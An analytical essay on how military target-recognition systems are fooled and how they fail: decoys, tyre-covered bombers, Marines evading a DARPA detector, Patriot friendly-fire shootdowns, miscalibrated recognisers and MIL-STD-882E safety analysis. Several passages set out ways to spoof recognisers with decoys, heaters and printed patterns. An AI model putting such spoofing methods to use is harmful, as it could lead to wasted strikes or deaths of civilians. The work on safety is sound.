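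Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said at a think-tank event in September 2024 that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to the CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* read too much into the remark by presenting it as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose. In making the point, Moore named neither Russia nor any missile, and she gave no failure rates. She was also talking about learned models, whereas The War Zone's theory concerned image matching. Her remark is decent evidence that American officials regard the weakness as real, but it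 does little to show what Russian ground crews had in mind.

Evidence from the war does not settle whether tyres laid on aircraft confuse targeting software either. DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at five Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled close by in lorries. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists Olenya among the five. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cautiously repeats some reports that Ukrainian engineers had used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to find the bombers' weak spots. Museum aircraft presumably have no tyres on their wings, so the attack could have tested whether tyres confuse software trained on bare aircraft. But judging the result would require a count of hits on covered and bare aircraft,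 and human pilots flew the drones when the signal held, so they could have corrected the software's mistakes.

Anyone looking at the photograph can tell that the tyre-covered aircraft is a bomber. If the tyres do fool a model, they are a physical adversarial example, like a printed patch, except that somebody guessed the pattern instead of computing it. At Engels-2 the Russians also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, which are decoys.

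### The Marines and the robot

The Marine trial is the only one of the three cases that certainly involved machine learning. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on policy in the Pentagon, describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). His source is Phil Root, an official at DARPA. The agency's Squad X programme was developing sensors and robots to warn infantry of people approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines walked about in front of the system for six days so that engineers could train it to recognise people. Root turned the exercise into a game on the seventh day, which any Marine could win by reaching the robot and touching it undetected.

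All eight won. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. The system had learned to recognise a walking person, and none of these five looked like one.

The story is usually told to show that such software is brittle, as in WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023). It is good evidence that people can defeat a recogniser without any mathematics, but it is a poor measure of the detector's performance. A detector that spotted 31 per cent of such approaches would still miss eight independent ones in a row about one time in twenty, and these were not independent, since some Marines went in pairs. Root gave no false-alarm rate. He also remarked that people are harder to recognise than tanks, because a tank keeps its shape when it moves, so the result does not transfer directly to vehicles. Scharre himself cautioned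 that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

A human sentry would have heard the giggling and wondered why a tree was getting closer. The robot's camera may have captured everything in view, but the system did not use sound or the common knowledge that trees don't walk.

### A correct reading of the wrong object

The tyres and the cardboard box hide something real, whereas a decoy can work even when the recogniser measures the signal correctly. The clearest example is Russia's use of cheap unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, alongside its armed Shaheds. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which makes a small object look larger on radar by reflecting energy back towards its source, so the strong echo that the radar measures is real. According to Maurin, these decoys made up about half of some swarms and cost less than $10,000 each, compared with several hundred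 thousand dollars or more for a Western interceptor missile.

Let π be the share of real targets among the objects in view, and s the signature that the sensor records. The chance that an object with that signature is real is

P(target | s) = π P(s | target) / [π P(s | target) + (1 − π) P(s | decoy)].

If targets and decoys produce s equally often, the fraction reduces to π. With 10 launchers among 50 objects it is 20 per cent, and training on that sensor's images cannot improve it. Defences against adversarial examples do not help. A certificate that small changes cannot alter the label "launcher" applies even when the label is wrong, and a model trained to disregard small differences may miss the drooping wing that reveals a copy.

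Decoys are rarely perfect. Suppose an enemy has 10 launchers and 40 decoys, and a recogniser accepts 95 per cent of the launchers and 60 per cent of the decoys. On average, it will report 9.5 launchers and 24 decoys, so only 28 per cent of its 33.5 detections will be real launchers. An attacker who fires one missile at each detection will fire about three and a half missiles for every launcher hit. Testing the software only on pictures of launchers would show that it recognises 95 per cent of them, but not how often it accepts decoys.

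Getting better at recognising launchers barely increases the share of detections that are real, which would rise only to 29 per cent even if the software accepted every real launcher. For half the detections to be real, the software would have to accept fewer than 24 per cent of the decoys, and nobody can measure that rate without decoys to test on.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a thermal camera accepts 95 per cent of launchers but only 20 per cent of the decoys that passed the first check, and the weapon attacks only what both sensors accept. The table shows the results for this case and after the enemy responds. All the rates are invented for illustration.

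| Situation | Launchers accepted | Decoys accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone, 40 decoys | 9.5 | 24 | 28% |
| Camera alone, 80 decoys | 9.5 | 48 | 17% |
| Camera and thermal, 40 cold decoys | 9.0 | 4.8 | 65% |
| Camera and thermal, 40 heated decoys | 9.0 | 19.2 | 32% |

The last row assumes that a heater lets 80 per cent of the decoys through the thermal check, which removes most of the gain. UNIAN reports that some decoys already imitate heat and radar signatures. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* describes transmitters that copy the radio emissions of real units. But heaters and transmitters cost money, so a second sensor makes deception more expensive even when the enemy can counter it. Sending ten heated decoys would get as many past both sensors as sending forty cold ones, so heating is worthwhile only if a heated decoy costs less than four times as much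 as a cold one.

Motion and context add information that no single image contains. Unlike a plywood decoy left in a field for a week, a real launcher drives off after firing, leaves tracks, and has a crew and supply lorries. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an inflatable F-35 will fool nobody unless it also mimics a signature and a "pattern of life". Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian crews who create this pattern by staying near fake Patriot air-defence batteries, moving the dummy radars and launchers, and tending them after a strike as if they were real. Patriot units using these methods have survived for more than three years, but they also move and defend themselves, so how much the decoys contributed is unclear.

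Context can also mislead the attacker. An analyst who knows that a launcher is operating in a certain wood is more likely to accept a dummy there as real, and Russian forces exploit this by placing dummies near real launchers. Software that weighs location or recent radar contacts would have the same weakness.

### Making a lorry look like a launcher

The errors described so far wasted missiles, but an enemy could also make a protected or friendly object look like a target. It might fit fake launch tubes to civilian lorries, hoping that the attacker will kill the drivers and take the blame, or put a false transmitter near a friendly convoy. None of the three cases involved this kind of deception, but the materials are no harder to find than those for a wooden HIMARS.

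If 500 lorries use a road in a day and a recogniser mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers, it raises 5 false alarms. If 20 of the lorries carry fake tubes and the recogniser mistakes 60 per cent of those for launchers, the total rises to about 17. The recogniser's error rate on ordinary lorries has not changed, so a test on ordinary lorries would not reveal the increase.

The sensible rule for firing also changes. If one in four apparent launchers is real, shooting at one may be worthwhile when the other three are plywood, but it is indefensible when they have people in them. Striking an occupied vehicle mistaken for a launcher would be an unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09 and probably also a mishap under MIL-STD-882E. The same software error can therefore waste a missile or kill the drivers, depending on the disguise the enemy chooses.

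Disguising combatants as protected people or vehicles also endangers civilians, though more slowly. Perfidy is the war crime of betraying an enemy's trust in a protected sign, for example by carrying weapons in a marked ambulance. Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that the ban exists to preserve combatants' confidence in such signs, and that automated classifiers complicate each element of the offence. The practical danger comes when developers retrain a model to treat ambulances as threats after an attack from one, which makes it more dangerous to all real ambulances. UNIAN mentions Russian soldiers who play dead when a drone appears overhead. A drone retrained to strike motionless figures in response would also strike the wounded.

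### People fall for decoys too

An experienced officer might think it unfair to demand that a machine be immune to decoys, because decoys have always fooled human crews and armies have fought on regardless. Finabel (2025), a body through which European armies cooperate, traces decoys back to the "Quaker guns" of the American Civil War, which were wooden imitations of cannon. In the Second World War, the US Ghost Army used inflatable tanks to fool the Germans. More recently, people probably chose the wooden HIMARS as targets, and they cheered the destruction of the rubber F-16.

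This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks machines are uniquely easy to fool. No study of the wartime cases compares people and software on the same decoys, and the software might do better. According to Modern War Institute (2026), the advantage of algorithms is the scale at which they can search, not necessarily their accuracy. However, the comparison with human crews starts to weaken when scale and speed are taken into account.

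An operator who spends two minutes on each of the 33.5 detections needs a little over an hour. If video of the first strike shows the splintered planks of a decoy ten minutes in, the operator still has time to look harder at most of the rest. Software that assigns a munition to every detection within seconds will have used them all before the video arrives. People may also respond to a doubtful signal by checking it. In January 2025 Maurin faked a radio call from a trench, knowing that the Russians were listening, and two minutes later soldiers came out of a bunker to search the position. A Ukrainian drone spotted them because they came out, but they had looked before they fired. A commander could impose a similar pause on a machine by releasing munitions in small batches, though this would give up some of the speed that made the machine attractive.

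Crews also vary more than drones that run the same model. Twenty crews will each look at the F-16's wings slightly differently, and one may object, whereas twenty such drones will give nearly the same answer to the same view. An enemy who captures one drone can test decoys on it until one fools it, then build that design in quantity. Crews share training and habits, so their judgements are never fully independent, but an enemy can't capture a crew and query it ten thousand times.

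Uniformity also helps the defender, because one update can correct every drone at once. Maurin expects a new decoy to work only during a "window of first exposure", before developers add it to the training data. The length of that window depends on how fast they work. Moore complained at CSIS that retraining could take six months, while the enemy might swap the tyres for something else the next day. Her host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week. At that rate, tactics would change about 25 times between updates to a model that is updated twice a year. By contrast, a crew that hears about a new decoy over the radio in the morning can allow for it by the afternoon.

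Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's troops are already learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. Commanders also drill the troops to notice when their own machines are wrong.

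## Recognition failures without an attacker

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq without any enemy deception. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, sorts them into classes such as aircraft and ballistic missile, and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. It used classification rules written by people and no neural network. But the system had to classify objects in conditions that the rule writers had not planned for, a problem similar to distribution shift in a learned model. Official inquiries examined the results in detail.

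### The Tornado

A Patriot missile struck a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet in the early hours of 23 March, local time, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. They queried its identity electronically, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

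Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could do so. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria reduce misses but cause more false alarms, as a low score threshold does in a learned recogniser.

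The electronic query should have caught the error. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The codes included Mode 1, which was unencrypted and used by coalition aircraft, and Mode 4, which was encrypted. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

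Patriot also used the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The same fault therefore helped to cause the wrong classification and blocked the reply that would have prevented it.

The Board said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns at a general's request, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), perhaps counting from a later moment. Either way, the crew had little time to question the screen, and the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Had they waited,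 Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the aircraft, but it listed seven other contributory factors. The Board's list is more useful for designing a recogniser, because transponders will sometimes fail and the classification rules should allow for that.

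### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this precaution failed on 2 April. A ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and the tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The shot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

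Accounts of the supposed missile differ. Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In Hawley's account, radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Riggs, a television reporter embedded with the battalion, lends some support to Hawley's account in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He repeatedly saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. His sources also said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the exact cause may never be known.

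Agreement between the stations made the error worse. Central Command's summary describes operators becoming "increasingly confident" as matching reports arrived. Three stations that each err 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons will all err together once in a million cases, but they may do so once in a hundred if one cause affects them all. Several recognisers that share training data can mislead an operator in the same way.

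A crew with more time avoided a second loss that night. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, a battery about 100 miles further back saw the other F/A-18 in the pair appear as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, which could show whether an object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

### What the tests had left out

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in the first 30 days of the war, Patriot had nine engagements with ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The committee judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

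The two shootdowns amount to one for roughly every 20,000 flights, a rate that might look acceptable in test results. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. With the same two errors and 900 incoming missiles, the share would have been 0.2 per cent. The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft can therefore rise almost a hundredfold when fewer missiles arrive, even if the chance of misidentifying each aircraft stays the same.

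Showing that errors are this rare takes many trials. If a test produces no errors in n independent trials, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in 20,000 would therefore take about 60,000 error-free flights, more than the coalition flew in those 30 days. Simulation can supply that many trials, but it helps only if it reproduces the faults that matter. Riggs describes a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice.

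Some of the danger was known before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army assumed operators would compensate for this, but no test verified the assumption. In a briefing described by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

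The errors that tests did reveal needed to lead to new software, different training or limits on automatic fire, so more testing alone would not have been enough. A Pentagon assessment for the 2005 fiscal year, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, called for simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and for trials in large joint exercises. Improvement was slow, and in a 2006 test of updated software, Hawley's team still saw friendly shootdowns and the conditions that cause them too often. His 2017 account reports that similar incidents continued in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

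### The Air Force recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that had learned to recognise targets from data. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, developers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although it estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

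These figures are spoken estimates. Defense One gives neither the number of images nor the rule for counting an answer as correct. If the program got five out of 20 images right, for example, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. Simpson was describing a test, but Air Force Times repeated the numbers in 2026 and described the accuracy as achieved "in real conditions".

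The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. Separating their effects would take eight trials, one for each combination of sensor (old or new), angle (old or new) and number of missiles (one or several).

The angle alone could have mattered a good deal. A camera that looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal sees an upright object of height h with an apparent height of

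h × cos θ.

A launch tube raised 10 metres appears 8.7 metres tall from 30 degrees above the horizon and only 0.9 metres tall from 85 degrees. A network that had learned to detect a tall, thin shape would find almost nothing like it from overhead.

Simpson blamed the training data, and Defense One explains why better data are hard to find. A car company can send vehicles out to photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Developers increasingly use artificial images instead, but these differ from the real images a system sees in use. Peng and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved from simulated to measured radar images.

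### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

Simpson's program was badly calibrated. A calibrated model satisfies

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every level of confidence c. On Simpson's figures, an operator who expected 10 mistakes in 100 answers would have met 75. If a weapon's rule were to fire whenever confidence exceeded 80 per cent, the rule would have offered almost no protection.

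Testers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. If the program's average confidence was 90 per cent, its ECE was at least 0.65, however its answers were divided among the groups. The grouping matters because errors in different groups can cancel out in an overall comparison. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time whether its confidence is 90 or 50 per cent, and it gives each level equally often. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.2.

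Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax function turns them into scores. In a recogniser with ten classes, for example, setting T to 4 lowers a winning score of 0.90 to 0.25 if the nine losing classes have equal raw outputs. That would have matched the accuracy in the new view. But if the recogniser was right 90 per cent of the time in the old view, the same setting would make it badly underconfident there. Developers choose T from images they already have, so they would have had no reason to choose 4.

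Calibration can also fail when the sensor and the view stay the same. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of launchers and lorries and learns to give a certain image a 90 per cent chance of showing a launcher, or odds of nine to one. On a road where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the odds become 9 × (1/99), or one to eleven, and the true probability is about 8 per cent. Developers can correct this error if they know the new proportion. The Patriot crews faced a similar change, since allied aircraft vastly outnumbered the missiles they expected.

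Better calibration would not have made Simpson's program more accurate. But if a program was right a quarter of the time and reported 25 per cent confidence, its operators would know to check its answers.

### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

A recogniser can score well on a test by using features unrelated to the target. If most of the tanks in a training set stand on gravel and most of the trucks on grass, the network can reduce its loss by learning to tell gravel from grass, because the training procedure doesn't require it to use features of the vehicles themselves.

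If the vehicle and the ground are treated as independent evidence, their odds multiply. Suppose the vehicle's shape favours "tank" by 3 to 1 and the gravel favours it by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 60 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If the tank moves to grass that favours "truck" by 20 to 1, the combined odds of "tank" fall to 3 to 20, or 13 per cent. The network then classifies the tank as a truck with 87 per cent confidence, although the vehicle looks the same.

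The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the MSTAR radar images relied more on the background than on the vehicle, yet made few errors on unaltered test images. Because the team split the images at random, similar patches of ground could appear in both the training and test sets, so a network that had learned to recognize the ground could still do well.

The finding about the background is only suggestive, because it came from highlighting the most influential parts of each image. A vehicle blocks the radar beam and casts a shadow on the ground behind it, and the shadow's outline carries information about the vehicle. A network that uses pixels outside the hull may be relying on that outline, which would still be useful in a new place, or on soil texture, which would not.

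Developers can use altered images to test whether a network recognizes a vehicle or the ground around it. They can remove both the vehicle and its shadow and have the network classify what remains. With ten equally common vehicle types, it should be right about 10 per cent of the time, and a much higher score would mean that it can identify the type from the ground alone. They can also paste each vehicle, with its shadow, onto ground taken from images of another type. The drop in accuracy measures how far the network depends on the ground. But pasting can leave visible seams, so a test on images of the same vehicles at a new site would be more convincing.

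### Bad weather and average scores

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to identify targets. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The article gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so it does not show whether they would have done better. The software may also have improved since 2024.

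The overall figure depends on how many difficult images the test contained, so a buyer who knows only that figure cannot predict how the software will perform in a different mix of conditions. If one image in five came from bad conditions and Maven got 30 per cent of those right, it must have got 67.5 per cent of the others right to average 60. In a winter campaign with bad conditions half the time, the same software would average about 49 per cent.

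Training a model for one set of conditions can also make it worse in another, as Liezenga and colleagues found when they retrained a detector on drone footage. Developers who retrain a recogniser for snow therefore need to test it again in summer.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

A recogniser that detected when an image differed from its training data could withhold a classification. The simplest method rejects any image whose highest class score falls below a threshold. This method would have prevented few of the errors in Simpson's program, whose scores were high when it was wrong.

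Another method measures how far an image lies from the training images. It uses the shorter list of numbers, called features, that the network extracts before choosing a class. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is

d² = Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the image's value on feature i, μᵢ is the average over training images of the predicted class, and sᵢ is the standard deviation. Take two features with bell-shaped distributions. About 95 per cent of familiar images will have a d² below 6. An image that lies one standard deviation from the average on the first feature and 3.5 on the second has a d² of 13.25, so the detector rejects it.

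The detector can fail because the network learned those features to separate its training classes. If length and surface texture were enough to tell tanks from trucks, the network may have learned little else. A hay baler of the right length and texture would then have features close to those of the average tank, and the detector would accept it. Detectors generally catch a radically different input, such as a photograph given to a radar model, more easily than an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles a familiar one.

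When unfamiliar images are rare, most of a detector's warnings can also be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80 of them but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest. It will issue 575 warnings, of which only about 14 per cent are correct, and miss 20 unfamiliar images. Operators who repeatedly check warnings and find nothing wrong may start to ignore them.

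Judging a whole batch is more reliable. If a detector normally rejects 5 images in 100 and then rejects 20, chance is a very unlikely explanation, provided the images are independent. Successive frames from a drone circling one field are nearly identical, so 100 of them may carry little more information than one. A weapon might also have to decide about its first target before it has collected a batch.

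Detectors of this kind flag unusual inputs, so they miss errors on inputs that look normal, and they would miss a good decoy for the same reason. The Tornado's descent fell well within Patriot's broad criteria. Riggs's sources described the track that led to the F/A-18's loss as a highly credible missile, unlike any false track the crew had seen.

The meaning of a familiar object can also change. On the first day of the US-Iran war in February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reports that the building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that sources briefed on preliminary findings blamed coordinates based on outdated intelligence. The article does not establish that image recognition selected the school. But a recogniser that had learned to label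 such a building "military" could keep doing so after it became a school, and its detector would have no basis for flagging the building if it looked much the same.

Even after a correct warning, someone must decide what to do. A drone looking for tanks can usually pass over a doubtful one, but a battery defending troops against missiles takes a risk by waiting. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, according to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command centre. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

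## Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E

Echo Battery's officers did not learn to distrust their screens until a war had begun. Hazard analysis is meant to find such dangers earlier, while engineers can still change the design. US weapons programmes use MIL-STD-882E for this analysis. Pentagon system-safety officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that department policy makes each programme's lead systems engineer responsible for applying the standard's method.

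### From a possible accident to a signature

Suppose an armed drone patrols a road and, without an operator confirming the shot, fires a missile at any vehicle its recogniser scores 0.80 or higher for "tank".

MIL-STD-882E divides the safety work on such a weapon into eight steps. Programme staff first write down how they will manage risk and which outside requirements apply. They then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people use the system and its operating environment, and consult accident records from similar systems. For the drone, one hazard is that the recogniser may label an occupied bus "tank" while the missile is armed. Staff record each hazard in a tracking system that they keep up to date for the life of the weapon.

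The third step is to rate the severity and probability of the mishap that the hazard could cause, which together give the risk level. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, leave someone with a permanent total disability, cause irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A negligible mishap costs less than $100,000 or causes an injury that does not result in a lost workday. Probability ranges from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A separate level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist.

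| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The fourth and fifth steps are to choose mitigations and put them in place. The standard ranks the options by how well they generally work. The best is a design without the hazard, such as a drone that carries no missile. Design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, such as a smaller warhead, rank second. Added devices, such as a second sensor that must agree before the missile can launch, rank third. Warnings rank fourth, and procedures and training rank last. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could be catastrophic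 or critical. The 2003 order to keep Patriot launchers on standby was a procedure, and it failed when one officer changed the launchers' status.

In the sixth step, engineers verify that each mitigation is in place and works. An official must then accept the remaining risk before anyone exposes people or equipment to it. Separate Pentagon instructions set how senior the official must be. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the weapon's users must also formally agree. The last step continues after troops receive the weapon. The programme office watches for new hazards, and if a known risk turns out to be higher than expected, an official must accept it again.

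### Why software has its own scale

MIL-STD-882E has engineers grade software by the severity of the outcome and by how much control the software has over the hardware, rather than by severity and probability alone. This is because the probability of failure is harder to estimate for software than for hardware. Engineers can tell how often a bearing wears out from records of thousands of similar bearings, but code does not wear out. A faulty line goes wrong whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise, and it may run for years before they do. Most software is also written for one application, so there are too few identical programs in similar use to work out a failure rate.

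MIL-STD-882E sorts software into five control categories. Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, and no person or other system has a chance to detect an error and intervene safely. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately. Redundant fault tolerant software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition. Influential software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap. Software in the fifth category has no effect on safety.

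Combining control with severity gives the software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding grade.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

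The index determines the level of rigor, which is how much safety analysis and testing the software must undergo. At index 4, the programme must run safety-specific tests. Index 3 requires those tests to be in-depth and adds an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 extends the analysis to the design, and index 1 extends it to the code as well. Index 5 requires no safety-specific testing or analysis. The mishap still receives its risk level from the first table.

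Machine learning weakens one of the reasons for this separate scale, because testers can estimate a recogniser's error rate by running it on labelled images. Slides from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2021), suggest setting expectations for AI as probabilities of success. But a measured rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. The Air Force program that estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent achieved about 25 per cent on new data. The standard's caution about software probabilities is therefore still justified for a recogniser.

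### Grading the drone

If the drone's missile hits a bus, it will probably kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. Nothing can intervene between the recogniser's score and the launch, so the software control category is 1. Together these give a software criticality index of 1, the most critical level.

Giving an operator ten seconds to press a stop button might move the recogniser into category 2, but the index would still be 1. The index becomes 2 only if the operator must complete each firing command and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.

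*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), by the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, explains how to do the required work. It contains 13 tasks, and the first two are plans, one by the government and one by the developer. The table groups the other eleven and shows whether the work in each group would reveal that a printed pattern on a bus's roof makes the recogniser score the bus 0.84 for "tank", although the code runs exactly as written.

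| Task | What engineers do | Would it reveal the spoofed bus? |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary and functional hazard analysis | List what the system does and what happens if each function fails | It would show that a false "tank" can kill, but not that a pattern can cause one |
| Requirements analysis and tracing | Link each safety requirement to a hazard, the design and the code | Only if someone has written a requirement about deception |
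| System and subsystem hazard analysis | Look for causes inside each part and where parts meet | It could show that one camera decides everything |
| Code-level analysis | Examine the most critical code | No |
| Test planning and monitoring | Check that tests cover the safety functions and meet set criteria | Only if the test images include such patterns |
| Risk assessment | Reassess each hazard and its mitigations | Only if an earlier task had found the problem |
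| Life-cycle support | Review changes to the system and its use | Possibly, after the first case in the field |

The method can trace a requirement about deception through to the test report, but only if someone has written that requirement. Suppose the drone's specification allows the recogniser to label no more than one bus in 1,000 as a tank. The developer runs it on images of 10,000 ordinary buses, gets four false alarms and passes. If the specification set the same limit for buses with patterns designed to deceive the recogniser by a team with access to the model, the tracing task would link that limit to a hazard, a part of the design and a test.

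The guide warns that a safety programme will probably fall short if the contract's statement of work omits the necessary tasks. It also allows the government and the developer to tailor the level-of-rigor tasks by agreement, so a programme could add attack tests.

### What a code check can see

Code analysis is the main addition at index 1. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, by the Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), gives the example of modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

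The drone fires if three conditions hold: the score is at least 0.80, the vehicle is inside the permitted area, and the missile is armed. Four tests are enough. In the first, all three conditions hold and the drone fires. In each of the others, one condition fails and the drone does not fire. The tester can run all four without an image by entering a score of 0.84 or 0.50. When the patterned bus scores 0.84, the software follows the same path as in the first test, which it passed.

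Checking the network's code would not help much either. That code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single image can run nearly every line of it. The decision to call a bus a tank depends on the weights. The standard's definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so the weights should be within its scope. But nobody can inspect a weight of 0.05 and tell whether it is right. Testing every possible input is also impossible. A grayscale image of only 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

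Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing the index 1 tasks for a machine-learning function would probably be impossible, which leaves "a considerable gap in software safety". Their claim that the lack of guidance will prevent certification seems too strong, because the standard provides for unfinished work. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept the risk.

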